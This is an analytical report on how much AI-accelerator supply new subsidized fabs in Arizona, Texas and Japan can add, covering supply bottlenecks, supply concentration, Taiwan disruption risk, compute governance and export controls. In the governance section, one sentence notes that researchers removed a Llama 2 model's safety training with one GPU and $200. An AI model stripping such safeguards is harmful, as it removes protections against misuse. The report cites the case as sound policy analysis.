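A fab running 20,000 wafers a month could make about 5 million large AI accelerators a year if it made nothing else and had all the memory and packaging it needed. The subsidized fabs will supply far fewer than that for years because most have not opened, they have other customers, and memory and packaging are scarce.

### From wafers to accelerators

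The number of dies on a wafer depends on the wafer's diameter *d* and the area *A* of each die. A common approximation is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, since rectangles don't fill a circle. For a 300 mm wafer and an 800 mm² die, which is close to the largest a lithography machine can print, the formula gives about 64 dies.

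At a 65 percent yield, about 42 of those dies work. A Blackwell accelerator uses two large dies, so one wafer supplies about 21 packages, and 20,000 wafers a month would supply about 5 million packages a year. This calculation is only an illustration. Epoch AI puts typical yields at advanced nodes between 50 and 85 percent, which would give 16 to 27 packages per wafer. Packaging failures also destroy some good dies.

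Real fabs also make products other than AI chips. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the first Arizona fab in 2026. If those chips average 60 to 100 mm² and 85 percent of them work, Apple needs roughly 9,000 to 15,000 wafers a month. When TSMC described its Arizona expansion in July 2026, it gave the spending and the number of fabs but not the wafer capacity, so 20,000 wafers a month is an assumption for Phoenix. If that figure is about right, Apple uses half the capacity or more, and NVIDIA shares the rest with AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm. With 5,000 wafers a month, NVIDIA would get about 1.3 million Blackwell-size packages a year.

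The other projects have published or reported capacities. The table applies the same 21 packages per wafer to each.

| Fab | Wafers a month | Packages a year if it made only accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Taylor (goal) | 50,000 | 12.6 million |
| Rapidus, Chitose (planned start) | about 6,000 | 1.5 million |
| Rapidus, Chitose (after expansion) | 25,000 | 6.3 million |
| TSMC, second Kumamoto fab (first phase) | 6,000 | 1.5 million |
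| TSMC, second Kumamoto fab (figure in Taiwan's approval) | 15,000 | 3.8 million |

The Samsung and Rapidus figures are the least realistic, because neither company has shown a 65 percent yield on dies this large. If only 13 percent of large dies worked at Taylor, as in the earlier yield example, the fab would make about 2.5 million packages a year instead of 12.6 million. Tesla's announced contract would fill only about a sixth of the fab's planned capacity.

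### The smallest of three limits

An accelerator needs processor dies, high-bandwidth memory and a place on a packaging line. Output can't exceed what the scarcest of the three allows.

TSMC's CoWoS packaging also uses 300 mm wafers, which hold the processors and memory while machines connect them. A package with two 800 mm² processor dies and eight memory stacks, each 11 mm by 11 mm, covers at least 2,568 mm². About 14 packages fit on a packaging wafer by the same formula. A fab that sent 20,000 wafers of processors a month to packaging would therefore need about 30,000 packaging wafers and 3.4 million memory stacks a month.

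That much memory would be hard to find. NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell accelerator, carries 288 gigabytes. At $12 a gigabyte, the low end of a range that Epoch AI uses for an older type of memory, 5 million B300s a year would need about $17 billion of memory. That is about half of the world market for high-bandwidth memory in 2025, which was about $35 billion.

Suppose an accelerator maker gets 20,000 processor wafers, 25,000 packaging wafers and 2.4 million memory stacks a month. The table shows how many packages each input would allow and what happens if the company gets more of one.

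| Packages a month allowed by | At the start | With 10,000 more processor wafers | With 800,000 more memory stacks instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 420,000 | 630,000 | 420,000 |
| Packaging | 350,000 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Memory | 300,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| **Actual output** | **300,000** | **300,000** | **350,000** |

Memory was already limiting the number of accelerators, so the extra processor wafers add none. The extra memory allows more accelerators to be built, until packaging becomes the limit.

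In practice a foundry would sell the surplus wafers to someone else. Because foundries can reassign capacity this way, a new fab can add to the supply of AI accelerators without making any itself. If Apple moves an order from Taiwan to Arizona, TSMC can offer the freed capacity in Taiwan to NVIDIA, provided both companies' chips use the same node. Total capacity at each node therefore matters more to the world's supply of AI chips than which customers the Arizona fabs serve.

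Processor wafers are a small part of the cost of making an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that chips from the four largest designers used $52.1 billion of components in 2025, including $31.5 billion of memory and only $7 billion of processors. The fabs in Phoenix, Taylor, Kumamoto and Chitose add to the supply of processors, but none of them makes high-bandwidth memory.

### Which limit binds in 2026

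Packaging was the tightest limit at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98 to 99 percent of CoWoS capacity around then, and 83 to 86 percent from the second quarter of 2025, after TSMC expanded that capacity. Memory then became the main limit. By the last quarter of 2025, the four were using 97 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory. They used about 10 percent of advanced processor wafers in 2025, slightly below Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 12 percent.

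In 2026 processor wafers became scarce as well. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, names processor wafers and memory as the tightest limits on AI chip supply. TSMC was using about 70 percent of its 3 nm capacity in early 2025, but since late that year it has run at or above 100 percent, partly by delaying maintenance. It reportedly turned down requests from NVIDIA and Broadcom for more capacity.

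A few months before wafers ran short, AI designers had used only a tenth of them, averaged over the 3 nm and 5 nm families. But the newest accelerators, including NVIDIA's Rubin and Google's seventh-generation TPU, need 3 nm in particular, as do many phone chips. TrendForce notes that 3 nm wafers are also used to make the base dies of high-bandwidth memory, the layer of logic at the bottom of each stack. AI agents have also increased demand for ordinary server processors, which TSMC makes for almost every designer.

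Memory is no easier to get. The three producers had already sold most of their 2026 supply, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. High-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, CNAS reports. The chief executive of SK hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030. Memory makers and TSMC benefit when customers believe supply is short, but rental prices also suggest a shortage. Renting NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier.

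The shortage of packaging capacity has eased but not ended. Epoch AI expects TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025. In June, TrendForce relayed a higher estimate of 120,000 to 140,000, plus 50,000 to 60,000 of new capacity at outside packaging companies. According to the same report, the gap between supply and demand should narrow from about 20 percent to about 10 percent by the end of the year. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so both estimates rest on analysts' sources. A company's bottleneck can also differ from the industry's. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of packaging.

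TSMC still sends most accelerator wafers made in Phoenix to Taiwan for packaging. Until its Arizona packaging plants open, reportedly in 2028, these wafers compete with Taiwanese wafers for the same packaging lines.

By October, TSMC still had far more demand than it could meet. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that C.C. Wei said he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC was expanding. A new 3 nm fab would therefore help the supply of AI chips more now than in 2025, although many of its wafers wouldn't lead to more accelerators unless memory makers expanded too.

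### How many AI chips the world makes

The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). These range from small, older chips to Blackwell, so researchers often measure computing power instead of counting chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses "H100-equivalents", which measure how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second relative to an H100. A Blackwell accelerator counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

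Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of 2025, with its later, lower figure for Amazon, add up to about 2.4 million chips with the combined computing power of about 3.7 million H100s. Blackwell accounted for about 890,000 of the chips and 60 percent of the computing power. Most of the individual estimates could be off by about 50 percent in either direction.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in the third quarter of 2026 would have been about 9 million H100-equivalents. The roughly 800,000 Google chips that Broadcom shipped made up about 2 million of these, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

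Nine million H100-equivalents a quarter equals about 15 million Blackwell accelerators a year. Packaging capacity gives a similar estimate, since 100,000 packaging wafers a month would be enough for about 17 million a year. The 1.3 million packages that NVIDIA might get from Phoenix would be about 9 percent of the 15 million. That would be a useful contribution from one fab, but world output grows by the same amount in about five weeks.

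### What the fabs could add by 2027, 2028 and 2030

A fab's opening date is a poor guide to its output that year. Wei told investors in April 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build and another two to three to reach full production volume (techsoda, 2026, *TSMC Q1 Earnings*).

The estimates below assume that each Arizona fab has a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month and that output at TSMC's and Samsung's new fabs rises steadily over two and a half years. Rapidus hopes to expand faster. The estimates exclude the first Kumamoto fab because its processes are too old for accelerators.

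| Wafers a month suitable for accelerators | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix | 23,000 | 31,000 | 40,000 or more |
| Samsung, Taylor | 18,000 | 38,000 | 50,000 |
| TSMC, second Kumamoto fab | None | Almost none | 5,000 to 12,000 |
| Rapidus, Chitose | None | Few or none | Up to 25,000 |
| **Total** | **about 41,000** | **about 69,000** | **about 95,000 to 127,000** |

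The Phoenix estimates are the most reliable because the first fab there is already running, and TSMC now expects the second to start production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026). The 2030 figure would be higher if the third fab opened early enough to add to that year's output. CNAS reports that customers had booked all of the fourth fab's capacity before construction began. The Taylor estimates depend on Samsung improving its 2 nm yield. Rapidus would reach the high end of its estimate only if it fixed its memory cells, finished its high-performance design kit and found customers in a little over three years.

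If a quarter of these wafers went into accelerators, and each wafer yielded 21 packages, the fabs could supply about 2.6 million packages a year at the end of 2027, 4.3 million at the end of 2028 and 6 million to 8 million at the end of 2030. The quarter is a guess, but it is well above AI's share of advanced wafers in 2025. Even at that share, the 2027 figure is only about a sixth of the world's estimated output in late 2026, and world output will have grown by then.

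Package counts will also become less useful as packages grow. TSMC already makes packages five times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that size. A package with four large dies does more work than one with two, but a wafer makes half as many of the larger packages.

### Expansion in Taiwan

TSMC is adding more capacity in Taiwan than in all its overseas locations combined. 郑 reports that it plans 13 leading-edge fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six elsewhere. One new 3 nm fab in Tainan is due to start production in the first half of 2027 and should open before TSMC's second fab in Phoenix. Another in Tainan, which TSMC announced in October 2026, is due to start production in the first half of 2028.

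TSMC also expects its annual output of 2 nm chips to double in 2027. These chips brought in 8 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed $25,000 a wafer, that revenue implies nearly 50,000 wafers a month. Because output was lower earlier in 2026, doubling the annual total would add perhaps 30,000 to 40,000 wafers a month, more than Phoenix's estimated output at the end of 2027. None of the increase will come from Phoenix, where TSMC won't make 2 nm chips until its third fab opens.

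TSMC can expand faster in Taiwan partly because it can convert existing fabs. It is moving 5 nm equipment to 3 nm production and shifting work between nodes, which takes much less time than building a new fab. So most of the growth in AI chip supply in 2027 and 2028 will probably come from Taiwanese fabs, with smaller additions from Arizona and perhaps Taylor.

### Power and data centers

An accelerator adds no computing capacity until someone installs it in a data center with enough electricity. According to CNAS, electricity was the most common limit on AI companies' expansion in 2024 and 2025, and chips became the tighter limit in 2026. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025.

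A B300 can draw 1,400 watts, and cooling, networking and other equipment raise the total to 2 to 2.5 times that. The 5 million accelerators from the illustrative fab would therefore need 14 to 18 gigawatts of new power supply every year. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. Even the 2.6 million packages a year estimated for the end of 2027 would need 7 to 9 gigawatts.

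Power shortages can reduce chip production as well as delay the use of finished chips. CNAS points out that a company expecting to run short of electricity will order fewer chips, which gives foundries less reason to expand. TSMC's schedule for the later Arizona fabs depends on the market, so slow grid connections for data centers could delay those fabs.

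## Whether the new factories make supply less concentrated and more resilient

A fab that adds little to world output can still be valuable if it keeps running when others stop. Its value depends on how much production relies on one place (geographic concentration) and on one company, wherever its fabs are (corporate concentration). TSMC's fabs in Phoenix reduce geographic concentration but not corporate concentration.

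### Who makes leading-edge chips, and where

NIST says TSMC makes over 90 percent of the world's leading-edge logic chips, but doesn't list the nodes it counted. Revenue figures are newer and better defined, but they include older chips. TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and the Chinese foundry SMIC had 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) forecasts a lower share for TSMC in 2026, 44 percent, because the research firm IDC counts a broader market that includes companies making their own chips.

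Estimates by location vary just as much depending on which nodes they count. The OECD groups all nodes below 6 nm because they require EUV machines and are used for AI accelerators. That would be the best cutoff for AI, but most published shares use a different one.

| What is counted | Date | Taiwan | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic chips below 10 nm | 2022 | 69% | None | 31% |
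| Capacity that uses EUV | Early 2020s | 80% | – | – |
| Capacity at 16/14 nm and below | Early 2020s | 68% | 12% | – |
| "Advanced" capacity | 2021 | 71% | 11% | 12% |
| "Advanced" capacity, forecast | 2030 | 58% | 22% | 7% |
| Chips at 5 nm or better, forecast | 2036 | About 80% | – | – |

The 2022 figures come from the SIA, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*. The next four rows are TrendForce estimates, taken from van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* and SemiMedia's *US advanced semiconductor capacity share projected to exceed 22% by 2030* (2025). The last row is a projection by Taiwan's economics ministry, as reported by Focus Taiwan.

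TrendForce and the ministry disagree less than the table suggests. TrendForce has used "advanced" for nodes as old as 16 nm, which includes Intel fabs that mainly make Intel's own processors. The ministry counts only the newest chips, and it has a political reason to reassure the Taiwanese public. Another TrendForce estimate, reported in SemiMedia, puts the US share of advanced capacity at 28 percent by 2030.

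US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has spoken of moving 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that "impossible," according to The Star's *Taiwan says 40% shift of chip capacity to US is 'impossible'* (2026). The economist Lien Hsien-ming expects less than 15 percent of TSMC's advanced production to be in the United States when President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Focus Taiwan's *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029* (2026).

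Phoenix is still far below even Lien's ceiling. Zeng reports that TSMC's target for 3 nm capacity is 165,000 wafers a month. The revenue shares in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) suggest roughly 150,000 more in the 5 nm family and, because 2 nm wafers cost more, fewer than 40,000 at 2 nm. If Phoenix makes the 20,000 wafers a month assumed earlier, it accounts for about 6 percent of TSMC's output at these nodes.

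### An index of concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each producer's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal producers score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives the largest producer much more weight than the small ones. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with a score above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

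The same formula works for companies and for places. In an invented example, TSMC makes 90 percent of leading-edge chips, all in Taiwan, and one rival makes the other 10 percent elsewhere. TSMC then moves 30 percent of its output to Arizona.

| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Shares by place | Taiwan 90, rival's country 10 | Taiwan 63, Arizona 27, rival's country 10 |
| Index by place | 90² + 10² = 8,200 | 63² + 27² + 10² = 4,798 |
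| Shares by company | TSMC 90, rival 10 | TSMC 90, rival 10 |
| Index by company | 8,200 | 8,200 |

TrendForce's forecast implies a smaller change. Based on its figures for each place's share, the index of geographic concentration would fall from about 5,300 in 2021 to about 4,000 in 2030. If Taiwan kept an 80 percent share, as its ministry projects for the newest chips, the index would be at least 6,400.

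The concentration index is misleading for AI chips if it covers only wafers. Most accelerator wafers made in Phoenix still go to Taiwan for packaging, so the factories there have barely lowered the index for finished accelerators.

### What rivals would have to achieve

The index by company falls only if other companies take market share from TSMC. If Samsung, Intel and Rapidus had equal shares, each would need 11 percent of the market, and TSMC would have to fall to 67 percent, to bring the index down to about 4,850. That is close to what the move to Arizona achieved for the index by location. The rivals' combined share would more than triple, and if the market doubled in the meantime, they would need to make over six times as many chips as before.

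At full capacity, Samsung's Taylor fab and Rapidus's plant would together process 75,000 wafers a month, less than half of TSMC's target for 3 nm alone.

Samsung and Intel each brought a 2 nm product to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's first 2 nm device arrived, according to TechInsights. But *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) reports that Samsung's foundry revenue grew 1.8 percent in the second quarter, to $3.26 billion, while TSMC's grew 12.1 percent. By the third quarter, TSMC was earning about as much from 2 nm wafers alone as Samsung's whole foundry business had earned in the second.

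Each rival has a different obstacle. Samsung needs competitive yields and stable output in Taylor, which Liang considers decisive for winning major customers. Intel has leading-edge fabs but needs outside customers to commit to large orders. Rapidus first has to get its memory cells working.

The American subsidies may have made it harder for Samsung and Intel to win customers from TSMC. A fab in the United States was one of the few things they could offer that TSMC couldn't, until the Commerce Department helped TSMC build its own. Customers who want American-made chips can now stay with TSMC and avoid redesigning their products for another manufacturer.

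Relying heavily on one company would be dangerous even if TSMC spread its fabs around the world. A computer virus halted several of TSMC's fabs in 2018, and a flaw in a shared process or software system could affect Phoenix and Taiwan at once. Customers couldn't quickly move to Samsung, because their designs wouldn't work there.

### If production in Taiwan stopped

Earthquakes, blockades and wars would affect chipmaking differently. TSMC has fabs in several parts of Taiwan, so an earthquake would probably stop only some of them, and many could restart within days or weeks. JASM's first fab in Kumamoto recovered from the July 2026 earthquake within about a week.

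A war could destroy fabs and kill or displace the people who run them. A blockade would leave the fabs intact but could cut off fuel, materials and exports. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, has warned that an interruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economics ministry dismissed the concern and said the supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026).

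Suppose all production in Taiwan stopped at the end of 2026 and did not restart.

After a week, the Phoenix fab would still be making wafers at its normal rate from materials in stock, but the supply of AI accelerators would already be disrupted because most packaging happens in Taiwan. Accelerators that had left the island could still reach customers, but finished wafers would pile up in Arizona.

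**After a year,** Phoenix could probably still make 4 nm chips. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) notes that many essential materials come from elsewhere, including specialty chemicals and light-sensitive coatings from Japan. Anything the fab bought only from Taiwan would need a new supplier, and testing one can take months. Engineers already in Arizona could keep a working line running, but they couldn't call on colleagues in Taiwan when yield dropped. The second fab would have more trouble, because TSMC would be starting up its 3 nm line without the people who had done it before.

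If TSMC used the whole first fab for accelerators, it could make enough processors for about 5 million Blackwell-size packages a year, a third of the world's estimated output in late 2026. But Apple and other customers would have to give up their wafers, and the line could not make 3 nm designs such as NVIDIA's Rubin. Other companies would have to package the chips, and they would need time to adapt a product designed for CoWoS. Actual output would therefore be far below 5 million.

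Memory would be a problem too, since some high-bandwidth memory uses base dies from TSMC. Samsung makes its own base dies at 4 nm, so it could keep supplying some of the market.

**Three years after the disruption,** Arizona might have two working fabs and its own packaging plants, if TSMC could finish them without help from Taiwan. It probably wouldn't have a newer process. C.C. Wei told investors that developing a node, building capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years (TSMC). TSMC had 10,000 people working on 1 nm research in 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and its planned research center in Arizona couldn't quickly replace them. Any new fabs that Samsung or Intel began building after the disruption would only be starting production.

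Phoenix would therefore preserve a small, useful supply of chips and the knowledge needed to make more, but it couldn't replace Taiwan. The Stimson Center likewise expects American fabs to supplement imports from Taiwan, and thinks domestic production is unlikely to keep up with demand.

### What a disruption would cost

Raymond Greene, who heads the de facto US embassy in Taipei, said in September 2026 that a conflict across the Taiwan Strait could cost the economy more than World War II, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026). His claim covers the whole conflict, so it doesn't show how much a fab in Arizona would save.

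TSMC's sales are a small part of any such total. At their third-quarter 2026 rate, they come to about $187 billion a year, well under 1 percent of the world economy. A much larger loss would have to come from other industries that stopped for lack of chips, or from damage to trade and finance that would happen even if Taiwan made no chips.

Nearly $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passes through the Taiwan Strait, including a third of China's imports in 2024, according to an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in Prokerala's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). These figures measure trade at risk, and the actual loss would depend on how long the strait stayed closed and how much cargo could take another route. Rerouting can also raise costs. Moving goods from Guangzhou to Tianjin by land, for example,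 can cost about three times as much as by sea.

The main loss for AI would be growth, because existing data centers would keep running. If the world's total AI computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, in line with sales, a year without new accelerators would leave the world with 40 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

### Hazards at the new sites

The new sites have their own risks. In February 2021, a winter storm cut power to Samsung's older fab in Austin, not far from Taylor, and Samsung took more than a month to restore normal production. An earthquake in 2018 blacked out almost all of Hokkaido, where Rapidus has since built its plant. Phoenix has little earthquake risk, but it is hot and dry and gets part of its water from the overused Colorado River.

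Spreading production still helps if the same event, such as a Texas storm or a Taiwanese earthquake, is unlikely to hit two places. Factories in Kumamoto would protect supply less well during a conflict over Taiwan than those in Phoenix or Taylor, because the conflict could disrupt Japanese shipping or draw in Japan, which hosts American bases.

Phoenix could also become a new point of concentration. If TSMC builds all its planned fabs and packaging plants there, they will depend on the same regional power and water supplies. The site it is considering in Texas would reduce that risk.

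### Stockpiles and spare capacity

A stockpile of processor dies would help sooner than a new fab. At the packaging yield and sizes assumed earlier, three months of the world's accelerator output needs about 180,000 processor wafers. At $18,000 each, they would cost about $3.2 billion, or about half of TSMC's American grant. Companies can store the dies for years. They could leave memory out of the stockpile, since most of it comes from South Korea and it would cost about four times as much as the processor wafers.

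Stockpiled dies would still be useless without packaging lines outside Taiwan. The wafers are also hard to get. 蘇 reports that TSMC's 5 nm, 4 nm and 3 nm lines are full, so storing a wafer would leave customers with about 21 fewer accelerators today. Stored chips also become outdated, although high rental prices for NVIDIA's four-year-old H100 suggest that this matters less during a shortage.

Spare capacity would last longer than a stockpile but cost more. TSMC's proposed Texas fab has a $14 billion equipment budget. Depreciation over five years would cost $2.8 billion a year, even if the equipment stood idle. Staff on an idle line would also lose the practice that keeps yield high. The only obvious spare capacity in the subsidized fabs has been at 28 nm in Kumamoto, which is no use for accelerators.

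A stockpile suits an interruption of a few months, such as an earthquake or a short blockade, but only working fabs outside Taiwan would help in a longer one. For AI, packaging plants outside Taiwan would make both the stockpile and those fabs more useful, and they cost less than leading-edge fabs.

### Taiwan's limits on exporting its newest process

Taiwan's government restricts how advanced TSMC's overseas fabs can be. Large foreign investments need approval from the economics ministry, and Taiwanese companies may not make their most advanced chips in China (Taipei Times, 2025). In July 2026, Taiwan approved a $20 billion TSMC investment in a fab and packaging plant in Arizona (Han, 2026). Because TSMC needs approval for each large investment, Taiwan has some control over the pace of the $265 billion plan.

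Taiwanese officials have described the limit on the technology TSMC can use abroad inconsistently. In November 2024, the science minister, Wu Chengwen, said TSMC could discuss making 2 nm chips abroad once it had moved to a newer process at home (TechNode's *TSMC considers overseas 2nm production after 2025* (2024)). The then economics minister, Kuo Jyh-huei, dismissed the limits as "old-time rules" (Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad*). But in March 2025, another minister confirmed that TSMC's American investment was subject to an "N-1" rule, which requires overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind (TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025)).

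Taiwan has since amended its law to let the government reject or cancel foreign investments that threaten national security or economic development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*. Officials have described a stricter "N-2" rule that would keep overseas fabs two generations behind (Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*).

The effect of N-2 on the second Phoenix fab, which will make 3 nm chips, depends on what counts as a generation. 3 nm will be two generations behind once A16 is in production if A16 counts as its own generation, but only when A14 arrives in 2028 if A16 counts as a version of 2 nm. The deputy science minister, Lin Fa-cheng, gave an example that suggests a lenient count, in which developing a 1.4 nm process at home would allow a 1.6 nm process to be exported.

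Under any version of the rule, TSMC must at first keep its newest node entirely in Taiwan, however many fabs it builds abroad. This affects commercial advantage more than resilience, because a 4 nm fab can still make Blackwell accelerators.

### Does moving fabs weaken Taiwan's protection?

Many people in Taiwan see TSMC as a "silicon shield". On this view, China hesitates to attack because it would lose access to the chips, and the United States has a strong reason to defend the island. That reason would weaken if American companies could get the same chips from Arizona. TSMC's July 2026 announcement of another $100 billion for Arizona added to worries about the shield, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

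The Taiwanese government's main reply is that most production will stay in Taiwan. TSMC has 19 advanced fabs and packaging plants there and is building 13 more. Economics minister Kung Ming-hsin said the United States would never have as many (Tseng, Lin and Chao, 2026, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*). Colley Hwang, president of DIGITIMES, argued in Taipei Times (2024) that Taiwan could build fabs in other industrial countries without giving away its lead.

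Others doubt that the fabs themselves protect Taiwan. Pham and Scholten argue that if TSMC could make advanced chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have more reason to invade, because it could seize the fabs and run them. They think an invasion would be self-defeating because TSMC depends on foreign suppliers such as ASML, which would stop serving captured fabs. If they are right, moving some production to Arizona does little to weaken Taiwan's protection. Their argument explains why China couldn't profit from capturing TSMC better than it explains why China wouldn't attack for other reasons, such as its claim to the island.

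Taiwan's deputy foreign minister argued in Taiwan Today that the real solution is to prevent a conflict, and that TSMC's foreign fabs remain closely tied to Taiwan.

Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, has the opposite worry, that TSMC's investment could give the United States a larger economic interest in Taiwan and help draw it into a war with China. This is plausible while Phoenix depends on Taiwan for new processes, experienced engineers and packaging, because losing Taiwan would also harm the American fabs.

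The small size of the Phoenix operation limits how much it can weaken the shield this decade. Phoenix makes about 6 percent of TSMC's advanced output and is expected to make less than 15 percent by early 2029, so the United States would still lose most of its supply in a war. The shield would weaken much more if Arizona could develop and package its own chips, which would also make it a good substitute for Taiwan.

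## What the new factories mean for governing AI through compute

Compute governance means using control or knowledge of AI computing hardware to shape how people develop and use AI. Governments can do this more easily when only a few factories make accelerators, because officials who want to track the chips or keep them from someone have few places to start. The same concentration leaves chip supply exposed to an earthquake or a war. The subsidized fabs give officials more factories to watch and, with Rapidus, another company. They also bring more production under American and Japanese law.

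### Why chips are easier to govern than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier to govern than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and send across a border. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips in a data center that uses a lot of electricity. A seller can refuse to supply chips to a particular buyer, and officials can count chips and measure their computing power. A handful of companies also control key steps of production, above all TSMC in fabrication and ASML in EUV lithography.

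Governments could use these properties to find out who is building powerful AI, to direct computing power toward projects they favor, and to enforce rules. The rules could apply to data-center AI chips without covering phones and laptops. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-center AI chips were less than 1 percent of all chips at 7 nm or below in 2022.

They also list serious weaknesses. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute each year, so a fixed limit gradually becomes less effective, although the most capable models still need the most compute. Some potentially dangerous systems need little compute. For example, researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2. Developers may also learn to split a large training run among many small data centers. Monitoring could expose private or commercial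 information, and a government that controls access to compute could abuse that power.

New fabs make little difference to any of these problems. They mainly affect how concentrated the supply is, which also affects one further objection, that a country that loses access to chips has a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

### Export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules also apply to chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a powerful enough chip made abroad falls under US law if its makers used certain American software or technology and the rule covers its destination or use. For example, according to Compute Law Blog, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American design software for a Chinese customer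 needs a BIS license. The same reasoning applies to accelerators made in Kumamoto or Chitose.

A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by ordering through a foreign subsidiary. Since November 2023, companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent have needed a license wherever they are located, and BIS confirmed this in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But until recently, such a company could rent the chips in someone else's data center. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, requires a license for chips going to data centers that supply a "significant" amount of computing power to these companies.

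The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An NVIDIA H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,840. The threshold equals about 760 H100s or 300 Blackwell accelerators. At 21 packages per wafer, 300 accelerators take about 15 wafers, roughly half an hour's output from a fab that runs 20,000 wafers a month. A fab can therefore send nearly all its chips to legitimate customers and still supply other buyers with enough to reach the threshold.

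The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

More chipmaking capacity could loosen one export control. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to sell NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China, and began to review applications case by case. BIS requires the exporter to certify that the United States has enough of the product and that the Chinese orders won't divert foundry capacity from American customers. Exporters will struggle to certify this honestly while foundries are full, but it will become easier as new fabs open, so the American subsidies could indirectly lead to more exports to China.

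### Foundries' checks on customers

A license requirement does little if the foundry doesn't know who its customer is. Huawei, which US sanctions bar from using TSMC, reportedly gave chip designs to another Chinese company, Sophgo, which ordered the chips from TSMC. Huawei obtained millions of dies for its Ascend accelerators this way in 2023 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar: AI Chipmaker End-User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes* (2026). TechSpot, citing Reuters, reported that TSMC could face a fine of more than $1 billion, because penalties can reach twice the value of the transactions.

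BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes it as closing a back door into chip fabs. A foundry must presume that any logic chip it makes at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip. ETNews's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026) explains how it can overcome the presumption:

- The chip's designer has approved or authorized status under the US rules.
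- The foundry itself verifies that the chip falls outside the restrictions.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved verifies that the finished chip has too few transistors to count, normally fewer than 30 billion.

Small designers without approved status have mostly used the packaging route. BIS has approved 24 packaging companies, six of them Korean, including Samsung.

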